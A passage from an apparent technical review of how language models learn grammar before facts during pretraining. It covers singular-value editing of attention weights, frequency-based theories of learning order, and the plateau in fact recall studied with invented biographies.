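Whether these results show stages depends partly on what counts as having learned something. If accuracy on a test climbs quickly to 60% and then slowly to 90%, it passes a fixed threshold of 50% early but a relative threshold, such as 97% of its final value, late. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tried both kinds of threshold on 91 small tasks and nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. With a fixed threshold, different models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. With a threshold relative to each model's best score, the order was not consistent across models. The RoBERTa results from 2021 use a relative threshold.

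Measured against fixed thresholds, the models learned to copy first. They then learned to perform simple operations on strings of letters, extract a fact from a passage, and work out what a word refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came next, and multistep arithmetic came later. So the models could generally find a fact in a passage before they could recall one from training. The checkpoints were tens of billions of tokens apart, which is too far apart to show when grammar emerged.

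Some changes are abrupt, such as the appearance of syntactic attention in BERT and the jump in acceptable prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens. Knowledge mostly grows more gradually. Pythia-12b improved slowly on EWoK, and the small models' preference for frequent countries faded but never disappeared. A model can also learn facts, such as what robins do, while its grammar is still improving, so any boundary between the stages, such as epoch 5 in the GPT-2 run, is partly chosen for convenience.

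Average scores on grammar tests level off within some tens of billions of tokens, while scores on many kinds of knowledge keep improving for much longer. Studies that test grammar and knowledge in the same model support this difference in speed, in models from 125 million parameters (RoBERTa) to 12 billion (Pythia-12b). The stronger claim that a model finishes learning grammar before it learns anything about the world conflicts with the early plateau on COMPS and with the BLiMP sets that models still fail. The OLMo 2 results extend to 32 billion parameters, but they support only the narrower finding that a model guesses by frequency before it answers correctly. None of these studies scored the same factual answers for both grammar and truth throughout pretraining, which would be the direct counterpart of the GPT-2 experiment.

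## What the singular values of the attention weights show

Gong and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer learns easy features before hard ones. They also conclude that, in a trained model, the small singular values of the attention weights hold elementary knowledge such as grammar, and the large ones hold specialized knowledge such as facts. If so, deleting part of each weight matrix could remove one kind of knowledge and leave the other. But the claim about singular values doesn't follow from their proof, and their experiment on GPT-2 lacks the comparisons needed to test it.

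### Splitting a matrix into components

Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each component responds to one input direction v and turns it into one output direction u. The singular value σ is the strength of that response. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values.

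For example, with a semicolon between rows,

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The first component has a singular value of 4 and turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4). The second has a singular value of 2 and turns (1, −1) into (2, −2). Deleting the second leaves [2 2; 2 2], which is the closest matrix of rank one to the original. This matrix still turns (1, 1) into (4, 4), but it turns (1, −1) into (0, 0). The effect of the deletion depends on the inputs, and if most of them lie along (1, −1), most of the outputs become zero.

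### What the corollary compares

In Gong and colleagues' proof, a single flat boundary can divide the two classes of easy features but not the two classes of hard ones. The attention matrix of their simplified transformer has two separate blocks, W, which acts only on the easy features, and V, which acts only on the hard ones. A corollary of the proof compares the traces of the two blocks (the sums of their diagonal entries). The trace of W is larger after the elementary stage, and the trace of V is larger after the specialized stage. The estimates behind this comparison depend on d, the number of dimensions in each kind of feature, and leave out constant factors.

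| | Trace of W (easy features) | Trace of V (hard features) |
|---|---|---|
| After the elementary stage | at least d log d | at most √(log d) |
| After the specialized stage | at most d log² d | about d^(9/8) log d |

The first comparison holds for any reasonably large d. The second requires d^(1/8) to exceed log d. If every constant is 1, that happens only when d is above about 200 billion, whereas the vectors in the smallest GPT-2 have 768 dimensions. The order may well reverse at a much smaller d, because the figure for W is only an upper limit, but the proof does not guarantee this for networks of realistic size.

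Gong and colleagues infer from the second comparison that small components store elementary knowledge and large ones store specialized knowledge. But a trace is a total, so it does not show how large the individual components are. A block with ten components of size 1 can have a trace of 10, while a block with a single component of size 5 can have a trace of only 5, even though its component is larger. The trace also does not always equal the sum of the singular values. Both are 6 for [3 1; 1 3], but [0 5; 0 0] has a trace of 0 and singular values that sum to 5.

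The details of the proof count against the inference. W learns almost entirely one component, along the direction that separates the two classes of easy features, and V learns approximately the sum of two components. The rest of each block is random noise, whose singular values stay small as d grows. The component for the easy features should therefore be among the three largest in the two blocks combined. It may be smaller than those for the hard features, but keeping the top 10% of components would normally keep it.

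The timing of the experiment is also a problem. Gong and colleagues apply their reading only to a fully trained model, yet they look for grammar in the small components at epoch 5, which they liken to the end of the elementary stage. W has the larger trace after that stage, so the same reasoning would place easy knowledge in the *large* components.

### Removing components from GPT-2

Gong and colleagues edited two checkpoints from the CounterFact run. At epoch 5 the answers were grammatical but mostly wrong, and at epoch 100 most were right. They decomposed all the attention matrices in layers 1 to 6, rebuilt each from a fraction of its components, ranging from 10% to 100%, and put the rebuilt matrices back into the model. They chose these layers because earlier studies had located syntax and simple factual knowledge there.

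At epoch 100, the model's factual accuracy rose as more components of the attention weights were kept, starting with the largest. At epoch 5, its grammar improved as components were added from smallest to largest. The results on HotpotQA were similar.

Both results would be likely regardless of where the model stored its grammar and facts. Keeping 100% of the components restores the original model in either order, so the scores must return to their original values. If keeping only 10% greatly lowers the scores, they must rise as more components are restored. In the run at epoch 5, the largest components return last, so an improvement in grammar near the end of that run would suggest that grammar depends on large components.

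Gong and colleagues do not report the two obvious controls, which would reverse the order in which components are kept at each checkpoint. Keeping the largest components first at epoch 5 would show whether they restore grammar faster than the small ones do. Keeping the smallest first at epoch 100 would show whether small components alone produce the grammatical but wrong answers expected under the theory. Researchers should also score both grammar and facts in each run, because a component that helps with both looks specific to one if only that one is measured.

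Even the reported result at epoch 100 fits awkwardly with a clean division of grammar and facts between the small and large components. Every correct answer to these prompts is also grammatical, so with only its large components the model must produce at least as many grammatical answers as correct ones. The grammar might come from parts of GPT-2 that the edit left alone, namely the feed-forward layers and the later attention layers, but then the small components in layers 1 to 6 are not the only place where grammar is stored.

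The edited matrices also differ from the matrix in the theory because they have no separate blocks for grammar and facts and contain everything GPT-2 learned in pretraining. Decomposing the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights would come closer to isolating what the model learned from CounterFact.

### Small components and factual answers

Gong and colleagues adapted part of their code from Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023). That paper, *The Truth is in There*, found that deleting small components can make a model's answers more accurate. Its method, LASER, keeps only the largest components of a single weight matrix and involves no further training. Sharma and colleagues tried it on matrices throughout GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and measured the effect using CounterFact.

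Sharma and colleagues' best single edit raised GPT-J's accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%. They selected the edit on a fifth of the questions and measured the gain on the rest, so the gain is unlikely to be an accident of the search. The benefit came mainly from cutting feed-forward matrices in the later layers, from about layer 20, while cutting the early ones did harm. They could also remove many components from the attention matrices, which Gong and colleagues edited, without much damage but with little gain.

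The size of the effect varies widely between models. On CounterFact, accuracy rose by only two percentage points in RoBERTa (from 17.3% to 19.3%) and in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (from 35.6% to 37.6%). On HotpotQA, GPT-J did not improve.

To see what kind of facts GPT-J recovered, Sharma and colleagues searched its public training data for texts that mention both the subject and the answer. Most of the recovered facts rarely appear in that data. GPT-J must already have stored something about them, since the edit added no information. Before the edit, it had often answered questions about these facts with a common word such as "the" or "of".

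Sharma and colleagues then rebuilt the matrix from its small components alone. On the same questions, GPT-J now gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language for someone's mother tongue. They hypothesize that the small components hold conflicting answers, which combine into a generic word, but they do not explain why training would put those answers there.

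This is the best evidence for something like Gong and colleagues' claim. A model that has learned the answer type but not the fact produces a wrong name of the right type, and here such names came from small components. But GPT-J could still write grammatically without those components. It answered more questions with a correct name, and removing them from a feed-forward input matrix raised its perplexity on its own training data only from 4.8 to 5.0. Other matrices could still supply the grammar, so this result cannot show that small components are irrelevant to it, only that a model can lose many of them from one matrix and still write almost as well.

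Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, offer an explanation based on the kind of layer. They applied LASER to a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and gave it the prompt "Madrid is located in". The probability of "the" fell from 0.50 to 0.03, and that of "Spain" rose from 0.08 to 0.30. Both words are grammatical there. The edit weakened a tendency to follow "in" with "the", which reflects word frequency more than syntax.

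They studied how such a habit forms by training a two-layer transformer on artificial sequences. In each sequence, a trigger token was followed, with equal probability, by either a generic token or a specific one. The generic token was the same in every sequence, but the specific token varied, so the model had to find it earlier in the text. The model learned to predict the generic token within very few steps and the specific one more slowly. The second feed-forward layer had stored the generic token, while attention had learned to find the specific one, so when the researchers removed that layer, the model gave the specific token a probability of about 0.98.

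The order resembles the two stages in factual recall, but here the split is between feed-forward and attention layers. Singular values mattered more directly in a version without feed-forward layers, where the generic token occupied a single direction of an attention matrix. Deleting small components filtered the token out when it was rare enough in the data. A habit's position in the list of components may therefore depend on how often the training data reinforces it, whether or not it involves grammar.

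Small components may matter to a model without storing one particular kind of knowledge. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) removed singular values from different parts of the spectrum and measured perplexity. Removing the largest did the most harm in every type of matrix, but the smallest tenth was also surprisingly important in feed-forward matrices. The output matrices of attention layers were less sensitive overall and had stayed closer to their random starting state. *SMoA* (2026), a paper on efficient fine-tuning, cites this work as evidence that removing small singular values can do the most harm after fine-tuning. GPT-2 at epoch 100 is heavily fine-tuned, so damage from removing its small components would not by itself show what they store.

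Perplexity averages over all kinds of text, while factual accuracy depends on a few words, so an edit can improve one and worsen the other, as LASER did in GPT-J. Neither measure isolates grammar. The BLiMP sentence pairs would come closer, and testing models on them after removing components would test Gong and colleagues' claim more directly than any of these experiments.

### How rank changes during training

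Other theoretical work covers how the number and relative size of the components change as a transformer trains. In *Transformers Learn through Gradual Rank Increase* (2023), Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that the rank of the difference between a model's current and starting weights increases step by step. They proved this for a simplified model with diagonal weight matrices and very small starting weights, and also observed it in experiments without those simplifications.

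Gradual growth in rank gives some reason to doubt that early knowledge ends up in small components. The first component to appear has the most time to grow, and if it stays the largest, whatever the model learned early would be among the largest components. But a later component can overtake an earlier one, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues did not classify components as holding grammar or facts.

Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, analyse a linearized transformer under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In the first stage, the weights grow from their small starting values and then line up with a target direction, a process they call condensation. The query and key matrices, which determine the attention pattern, hardly change. In the second stage, these matrices begin to train, and the normalized weight matrices approach a low rank.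 This can occur together with gradual rank increase, although the two sound like opposites. If two singular values grow from 1 and 1 to 100 and 2, both components have become stronger, but the normalized matrix is close to rank one.

These two stages are changes in the geometry of the weights. Neither corresponds to learning grammar or facts, and a model could go through both on data that contains no language. The late start of the query and key matrices could delay the recall circuit, but the analysis does not show that this is why the model learns facts later than grammar.

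*Focus and Dilution* (ICML 2026) finds a repeating cycle instead of two stages. It analyses a one-layer transformer trained on sequences in which each token depends only on recent ones. The vectors that represent tokens first condense to rank one while attention barely changes. Attention then grows and focuses on frequent tokens, and further changes in the vectors gradually dilute this focus. Finally, small differences among rare tokens open a new direction, and the cycle starts again. Experiments on Wikipedia text and simple children's stories support the predicted stages.

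Of these results, the cycle is the most relevant to whether grammar is learned before facts, because it links the order of learning to frequency. A model that learns distinctions among rare tokens late would also tend to learn the name of a particular twin city late. But rare words can be grammatically simple, and some facts involve only common words, so the cycle predicts grammar before facts only when the facts involve rarer words than the grammar does.

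## Why patterns shared by many sentences are learned before single facts

During training, a model has to name a city far more often than it has to name the twin city of Wellington. Nichani and colleagues prove that in a simplified transformer this difference is enough to produce a stage in which the model has learned what kind of answer a relation requires but nothing about the subject. Pan and colleagues use a related argument to derive a longer sequence in which grammar is learned first, then common facts, then rare ones. If frequency is the cause, a model should also learn very common facts before rare grammar. Each half of this prediction has some evidence, but from different models.

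### A subject and a relation hidden among noise

In Nichani and colleagues' task, each prompt is a row of tokens that includes a subject and a relation in random positions. Random noise tokens fill the other positions, except the last, which holds an end marker. The model has to find the subject and relation and remember the answer for each pair. Each relation has at most D possible answers, and no two relations share an answer, so a capital is never the answer to a question about presidents.

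For the proof, they use a transformer with one attention head and no feed-forward layer. It has linear attention, which omits the softmax that normally turns match scores into attention weights, and the vectors for different tokens are at right angles to each other. The score of an answer a is then a simple sum over the tokens z in the prompt:

score(a) = Σ k(z) v(a, z)

Here k(z) is how much the model attends to token z, and v(a, z) is how much that token raises the score of a. A softmax over only the possible answers turns the scores into probabilities. This model can't produce an ungrammatical word such as "went", so the theorem covers learning the answer type but not grammar in general.

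Under gradient flow, the weights of a subject or relation token z change at these rates:

dv(a, z)/dt = p(z) k(z) e(a, z)

dk(z)/dt = p(z) Σ v(a, z) e(a, z)

The sum runs over the answers, and p(z) is the share of prompts that contain z. The error e(a, z) is the fraction of those prompts where a is the right answer, minus the average probability the model gives a on them. Since k and v each speed up the growth of the other, they grow roughly exponentially from small starting values. Their growth rate is proportional to p(z), so they can become much larger for a token that is a few times more frequent than another.

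The theorem assumes that all pairs of subject and relation are equally common and that there are at least 8R√(2D) subjects for R relations. It also requires many noise tokens and very small starting weights. Under these conditions, the model's probabilities at some point in training are arbitrarily close to the distribution of answers for the relation alone, while the weights for subjects and noise tokens are still close to zero. Nichani and colleagues call this a "hallucination" stage, because the model gives a plausible answer without using the subject. The model's loss at this point is at the no-knowledge baseline.

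The proof first bounds how fast the weights of subjects and noise tokens can grow. It then shows that the relation weights grow large from near zero while those other weights are still negligible, and that they stay large afterwards. The loss then keeps falling until the predictions approach the answer distribution for each relation. A separate theorem shows that the loss eventually goes to zero, so the model learns every fact.

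### An example with 1,000 subjects and 10 relations

Suppose there are 1,000 subjects, 10 relations and 10 possible answers to each relation, all equally common. Each relation appears in a tenth of the prompts and each subject in a thousandth, so each relation is 100 times as frequent as each subject. Knowing the relation narrows the 100 answers to 10. Knowing the subject also narrows them to 10, because each subject has one answer for each relation. The two kinds of token are equally informative here and differ only in frequency.

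The limit on a subject's attention weight is

k(s) at time t ≤ exp(2p(s)t) × its starting value

With p(s) = 0.001, the weight can grow by only about 11% by t = 50. (Time here is roughly the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, so t = 50 is 500 updates at a learning rate of 0.1.)

One of the lemmas in the proof gives the time that a relation r needs to escape from near zero:

t ≈ log(growth factor) / (p(r) × distance)

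In this example, the distance between the relation's answer distribution and an even distribution over all 100 answers is 0.3. For the relation's attention weight to grow a hundredfold, t must reach about 4.6 / (0.1 × 0.3), or roughly 150. By then, a subject's weight can have grown by at most 36%. The lemma doesn't cover subjects, but the same formula would give them an escape time of about 15,000.

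The loss would start at 4.6 nats, the logarithm of 100. It would fall to 2.3 nats once the model had learned the relations, stay there for a long time, and then fall to zero as the model learned the subjects.

These times depend on distance as well as frequency, because the formula multiplies the two. The end marker appears in every prompt, ten times as often as any relation. But all 100 answers are equally common across those prompts, so the marker's distance is zero and it does not help the model choose an answer.

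With 10 subjects and 1,000 relations, the subject weights should grow first, because the mechanism doesn't inherently favour relations. A model asked for the capital of France might then name the French president, because it had learned which answers go with France but not which of them are capitals. The theorem does not cover this case, and Nichani and colleagues note that the intermediate stage can look different when subjects do not greatly outnumber relations. Testing it would be useful, since an account based on frequency predicts that the usual order would reverse.

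### How well the theorem describes real training

With the constants in the theorem's proof, the example above would need starting weights smaller than e^(−10²¹), which is far smaller than any positive number a computer normally stores. The proof therefore shows that a relation-only stage can exist, but not that one should appear in ordinary training.

The experiments are more persuasive on this point. Nichani and colleagues trained the linear model on 16 subjects and 4 relations, with 8 possible answers to each relation. The loss began at about 3.5 nats, near the value for an even guess among all 32 answers. It then levelled off at 2.1 nats, the value for an even guess among the 8 answers to the given relation, before falling to zero. The theorem requires at least 128 subjects for this many relations and answers, so the stage can appear well outside the theorem's conditions.

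In this run, a relation appeared only four times as often as a subject. It was also less informative, because it narrowed the 32 answers to 8, while a subject narrowed them to about 4. By the formula above, the relation weights should have grown about 2.6 times as fast as the subject weights, and this modest advantage was enough to produce a visible plateau.

The researchers also trained an attention head with the usual softmax and random vectors that were not at right angles. Its relation-only loss, which counts any answer of the right type as correct, fell to zero while its total loss was still large. Its subject-only loss, which counts any answer that is true of the subject under some relation as correct, was also far from zero. The model had learned the answer types long before it had learned much about the subjects. Zucchet and colleagues measured the same stage in larger models trained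 on biographies.

### Text as syntax plus knowledge

Nichani and colleagues assume all facts are equally common, so their theorem does not cover which facts a model learns first. Pan and colleagues address this by treating training as compression. A model that predicts text can also compress it, because a token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as shortening the code.

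A compressed file also needs a description of the model that decodes it. The Kolmogorov structure function gives the shortest code for a text X when this description can take at most b bits:

h(b) = min [−log P_M(X)], over models M that take at most b bits to describe

When b is small, it is best to describe patterns that recur in many sentences. Suppose a grammar rule saves a tenth of a bit in each of a million sentences, and a fact saves 8 bits in each of three sentences. The rule saves 100,000 bits in total and the fact saves 24. The best small model should therefore contain grammar, a larger one should add common facts, and a still larger one rare facts.

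This argument concerns model size, not training time. To derive an order in training, Pan and colleagues add a model of how text arises, in which a piece of knowledge, such as Alice's birth date, comes first, followed by a template that expresses it. The same fact can become "Alice was born on January 1, 2000" or "Alice entered the world on January 1, 2000". The templates have a fixed number of parameters, while the amount of knowledge keeps growing.

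The knowledge comes from a random process that statisticians describe as a restaurant. Customers arrive one at a time and either join an occupied table or start a new one. The nth customer joins a table with N_k people with probability

(N_k − α) / (n − 1 + β)

and starts a new table with probability

(β + αK) / (n − 1 + β)

where K is the number of occupied tables. Each table is a cluster of knowledge and each customer is one mention of it. Popular tables attract more customers, but new tables keep appearing. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, controls how often they do, and β mainly matters at the beginning. In the long run, the ith most common cluster has a probability proportional to i^(−1/α), so a few facts are very common and many are rare.

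Pan and colleagues then consider the best possible predictor of such text after it has seen N sentences. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its average avoidable error per sentence is at most

d_knw / N^(1−α) + n_s d_syn / N

d_knw is the number of parameters in one cluster of knowledge, and n_s d_syn is the number in all the templates together. The second term, for syntax, shrinks faster because templates appear in every sentence and there is only a fixed number to learn. Pan and colleagues estimate that 1/α is between 1.35 and 1.5 for real text, based on models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. If so, a hundred times as much text would cut the syntax term by a factor of 100 but the knowledge term by a factor of only 3 to 5.

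Whether there is a distinct syntax stage depends on the sizes of the two terms. With 1/α = 1.5, and templates that together have 10,000 times as many parameters as one cluster, the terms become equal after a million sentences. Syntax is the larger source of error before that point and knowledge after it. If the templates had fewer parameters than a single cluster, the knowledge term would be larger from the start. (The formula is an upper limit, so the actual errors could cross at a different point.)

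The result that grammar comes first also follows partly from how Pan and colleagues define syntax. They assume that it is finite and that every sentence contains some of it. A template could serve only one rare kind of fact, but the formula combines all templates into a single term, so it can't show when the predictor learns a rare one. The theorem also describes an ideal predictor that makes the best use of the data, and a transformer trained by gradient descent could learn in a different order.

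### Common facts before rare ones

The order in which the model learns facts depends on how many times it has seen each one. In a second version of the theory, Pan and colleagues assume that the error on a cluster seen t times is at most a constant divided by t + 1. They justify this with a standard result about how estimates improve with more data. With 1/α = 1.5 and a million sentences, the most common cluster would appear about 380,000 times, the hundredth most common about 380 times, and the ten-thousandth less than once on average.

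Pan and colleagues tested this order by training transformers on invented biographies in which some people appeared much more often than others. At first the loss fell for everyone, though slightly more for people who appeared often. It then fell fastest for those people, and later for people who appeared less often. This is good evidence that frequency affects the order in which a model learns facts.

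The evidence for an initial syntax stage is weaker. Pan and colleagues infer it from the early drop in loss across all frequencies and do not report a separate test of grammar. But every biography also gives the model practice at naming a university where one belongs. Learning these answer types would lower the loss on all biographies, as in the relation-only stage. The early drop probably reflects learning of both grammar and answer types.

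Their theory doesn't formally cover data in which every fact is equally common, and in experiments with such data the loss did not follow the predicted curve. The GPT-2 run on CounterFact used this kind of data, since each prompt appeared once per epoch. The general argument that shared patterns are learned first still applies to that run, but the theorem of Nichani and colleagues fits it more closely because it assumes equally common facts.

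Pan and colleagues also argue, less formally, that instruction fine-tuning at first mainly teaches a model a new syntax, while the model keeps the knowledge it already has. This fits the earlier explanation that GPT-2 spent the first few epochs on CounterFact learning the answer format.

### Facts too rare for the model to keep

A model with limited capacity may never learn some of the facts in its training data. Pan and colleagues treat a model's memory as a fixed number of bits and ask how to divide them among clusters of knowledge so that the average error is lowest. Each bit should go where it reduces this average most. For a fact below a certain frequency, even the first bit would reduce the average less than another bit for a common fact, so the best division gives the rare fact no bits.

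Nichani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by proving that a learner with only B bits of memory must have at least a certain loss, and that storing the most frequent associations comes close to this limit. In both papers, when frequencies follow a power law, the remaining error falls with memory at the same rate.

In the experiments with biographies, a model with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave wrong answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, even when it was trained for more epochs. This threshold applies to one model and one dataset, but the pattern was similar on real text. Pan and colleagues trained models on FineWeb-Edu and tested them on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts. Small models could not answer questions about rare facts, and larger ones could answer more of them. The researchers estimated how common a fact was from the popularity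 of its answer, so the frequencies are approximate.

The small models that Chan and colleagues trained likewise gave the right country only after training on enough comparison sentences. A model may therefore never reach the second stage for the rarest facts. A small model could keep giving the wrong twin city for Wellington however long it trained, while answering correctly about more famous places.

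### The first updates on natural text

Both theories rely on artificial text with a clear division between the parts. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) instead derives what a transformer learns in its first few updates on natural text. The model has attention layers but no feed-forward layers, and all its weights start near zero. In the derivation, each group of weights first becomes a combination of simple statistics of the text, multiplied by a number that depends on the learning rate η and the number of updates s.

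The table gives these multipliers for a one-layer model that reads 100 tokens at a time, after five updates with a learning rate of 0.01.

| Weights | Statistics they first reflect | Multiplier | After 5 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | Which token directly follows which | sη | 0.05 |
| Value matrix | Which tokens appear earlier in the same text, combined with the above | s(s − 1)η²/2 | 0.001 |
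| Attention matrix | Which earlier tokens help to predict the next one | proportional to η⁴ | 0.00000035 |

The statistics also differ in size, so the multipliers do not give the exact strength of each pattern. But they show that the model learns which word tends to follow the last one before it learns which other words in the sentence to attend to.

The entry for token j following token i is

B_ij = P(i)P(j given i) − P(i)/V

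where V is the size of the vocabulary. Both terms contain P(i), the frequency of the first token, so the model learns what follows common words sooner than what follows rare ones. After "The twin city of Wellington is", it would first favour words that often follow "is", whatever the city. To use "Wellington", it needs the wider context, which enters through the value matrix.

This supports the frequency account but also shows that the distance between words matters. "Angeles" directly follows "Los", so a model can learn this name from pairs of adjacent words. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with a noun four words earlier, which a model can't learn from adjacent pairs. A model could therefore learn a name before a rule of grammar. Facts can also affect the weights very early. Im and colleagues expect the statistics about earlier words to capture links such as those between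 countries and capitals, although these links start out weak.

The theorem covers only a short early period of training, at most about 20 updates, each using the whole dataset, for a model that reads 1,024 tokens at a time. Im and colleagues report that the weights of a model trained on natural text matched the predictions beyond this period. Even so, the analysis is better evidence about what a model learns first than about how long it takes to learn a particular fact.

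### Why counting repetitions is not enough

In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) study how models learn new facts without losing old ones. Like Nichani and colleagues, they analyse a one-layer transformer with linear attention. They assume that attention changes much more slowly than the weights that link each token to possible answers. Those weights then move towards values that depend on how often the token appears with each answer. In this model, a fact is a set of counts spread over the tokens in a sentence.

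A token's weights change only when it appears in a prompt. At each appearance, an update multiplies the error in those weights by

I − ηzH

where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and z is the attention to the token. This fits the frequency account, because a relation word that appears 100 times as often as a name gets 100 times as many corrections.

But the matrix H depends on how the probability is spread over the answers. Wang and colleagues argue that a model learns quickly about an informative token such as "John", for which H is small. Their formula seems to suggest the opposite, because each update removes less of the error when H is smaller. Either way, two tokens with the same frequency can take different amounts of time to learn.

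The variety of sentences also affects what a model learns. Wang and colleagues invented 120,000 people with five attributes each. They trained one Pythia model with 160 million parameters on a single biography per person, and another of the same size on five differently worded biographies per person. Both models predicted the first token of the answer correctly about 95% of the time on their training text. On new wordings, accuracy fell to 15% for the model trained on one biography per person but stayed at 95% for the model trained on five.

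Their explanation is that when the biographies vary, a template word appears with many different answers, so the model pays less attention to it and more to the person's name. As expected, they found that in one-layer models, tokens that appeared with more varied answers received less attention, with a correlation stronger than −0.8. If this explanation is right, a model can learn less about a person from training on one sentence a thousand times than from training on a few different sentences. Grammar also benefits from variety, since the same constructions appear with many different words.

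### Frequent facts against rare grammar

If frequency determines the order of learning, a model should learn common grammatical constructions before rarer ones. To compare when a model learned two related constructions, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) replaced parts of the model's internal state and measured the effect on its predictions. Embedded questions, as in "I know what the boy saw", are about 15 times as common in a collection of English sentences as pseudo-clefts, such as "What the boy saw was a dog". The scores for embedded questions were close to their final level after 4,000 updates, while the scores for pseudo-clefts were still below their final level after 10,000.

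Pseudo-clefts might also be harder to learn. A 2021 experiment, summarised in *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), avoids this problem by varying how often the training text contained evidence for a single rule, subject-verb agreement. How well models followed the rule depended on how often that evidence appeared. This supports an effect of frequency more strongly than comparing two different constructions does.

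*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) provides another way to measure when models learn each kind of grammar. It trained three models with 60 million parameters for 2,000 updates and recorded when accuracy on each grammar dataset first reached 80%. Comparing these times with how often each construction appears would further test whether models learn common patterns earlier, provided the comparison also accounted for difficulty.

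The clearest evidence for facts comes from *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), which tested checkpoints of OLMo in several languages. The more often a fact appeared in the training text, the more likely the model was to recall it. This relationship appeared early in pretraining and grew stronger over time. The paper concludes that OLMo had memorised many common facts early on. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) similarly reports that common tokens are learned much earlier than rare ones, but its comparison does not separate grammar from facts.

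Results from *LMEnt* (2025) make it unlikely that a model learns facts strictly in order of frequency. The study followed facts over intervals of 20,000 updates and counted how many passages in each interval mentioned both the subject and the answer. The model forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times in an interval, and it learned 8% of those that appeared only 1 to 10 times. Some of the rare facts may have been common in earlier intervals. Lucky guesses could also account for some of the changes, because the test counted a fact as learned if the model answered at least one question about it correctly.

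The studies make it plausible that a model learns the capital of France before it masters pseudo-clefts. The early plateau on COMPS also suggests this, if sentences about what robins do are more common than some of the constructions in BLiMP. But the results for facts and for rare constructions can't be placed on a single timeline, because the studies used different models and tests, and an update in one model can involve far more text than an update in another.

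To test directly whether frequency decides the order of learning, researchers could train a model in two separate runs on text that contains an invented fact and an invented grammatical construction. In the first run, the fact might appear in one sentence out of 1,000 and the construction in one out of 100,000, and the second run would swap these frequencies. Both should appear in varied wordings, and researchers should test each with pairs of sentences, so that guessing scores 50%. If frequency decides the order, the model should learn the fact first in the first run and the construction first in the second. If it learned the construction first in both, that would favour an explanation based on difficulty, such as the one Gong and colleagues propose.

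## How the circuit for recalling facts delays their learning

A model can train on a fact many times without storing it if its attention does not connect the subject's name to the position where it predicts the answer. Zucchet and colleagues argue that this is why transformers trained on invented biographies stop improving for a time after learning which answers are common. Their strongest evidence is that this plateau disappeared when a new model used the attention patterns of a trained one. Other researchers have found the same plateau, but some of their results suggest that attention is not the only cause.

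### Training on invented biographies

Each invented person has a unique three-part name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city. Each biography has one sentence per attribute, in random order. Every sentence gives the name and the type of attribute before the attribute's value, as in "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics". The attributes are independent, so a model has to recall each one separately.

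The researchers generated a new biography each time a person appeared in training. With 20 training templates for each attribute and 720 possible sentence orders, each person has about 46 billion possible biographies, so a model could not succeed by memorising whole texts. Shuffling the sentences was crucial for good results.

Their standard transformer has eight layers and 44 million parameters, excluding its embeddings (the table of vectors for the vocabulary). They trained it from random weights on biographies of 64,000 people. Training took 16,000 updates of 128 biographies each, or about 32 per person.

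### A plateau that grows with the number of people

In a very short first phase, the model learned how common each answer is for each attribute, which brought its loss down to the no-knowledge baseline. The loss then stayed there for a while, and the model got almost no attributes right. Finally, the loss fell below the baseline as the model learned which answers belong to which people.

The same three phases appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, and in models with up to 400 million parameters. They also appeared in a recurrent network, which has no attention and carries information forward one token at a time, so a plateau does not require attention. But a recurrent network also has to learn to carry information from the name to the answer, which may delay its learning of facts in the same way.

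In runs with 4,000 to 256,000 people, the plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. Each update contains 128 biographies however many people there are, so doubling the population halves how often each person appears. The models therefore left the plateau after roughly the same number of biographies per person.

Wang and colleagues found the same plateau in Pythia-160M, whether they gave it one biography per person or several. The model's answers to prompts with the same template were more alike during the plateau than at the end of training, which suggests that at the plateau it relied on the template and mostly ignored the name.

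### Why errors do not reach the name

Zucchet and colleagues use the lookup account of recall to explain how a model completes sentences from the biographies. For "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in", the first attention layer gathers the parts of the name at "Zhu", where feed-forward layers look up the person. An attention head near the end of the network then copies the field of study to the last position.

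The lookup and the final copying step are hard to learn because each depends on the other. During training, the error at the answer travels backwards through the network to show each layer how to change. If δ is the error at the output of an attention head and α_j is the head's attention to position j, the part that reaches position j through the copied content is

α_j W_Vᵀ δ

Suppose 100 tokens precede the answer and the head attends to all of them equally. "Zhu" then receives 1% of the signal, and the rest goes to positions where the model has nothing to store about this person. If the head gave "Zhu" 90% of its attention, the signal there would be 90 times as strong, and the feed-forward layers could quickly learn to associate the name with statistics. But until those layers have learned something about the name, attending to it does little to improve the model's prediction.

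This slows learning but doesn't prevent it, because a weak signal still reaches the name. Zucchet and colleagues note that a model could make some progress before the recall circuit forms, for example by increasing the size of the name vectors.

### Borrowing attention from a trained model

To test this explanation, the researchers trained a reference model and saved checkpoints at up to 16,000 updates. They then trained a new model from the same random initial weights, using a method they call attention patching. Both models processed each biography, but the new model used the reference model's attention patterns in every layer instead of its own. The new model's other weights trained normally, while the reference model stayed fixed.

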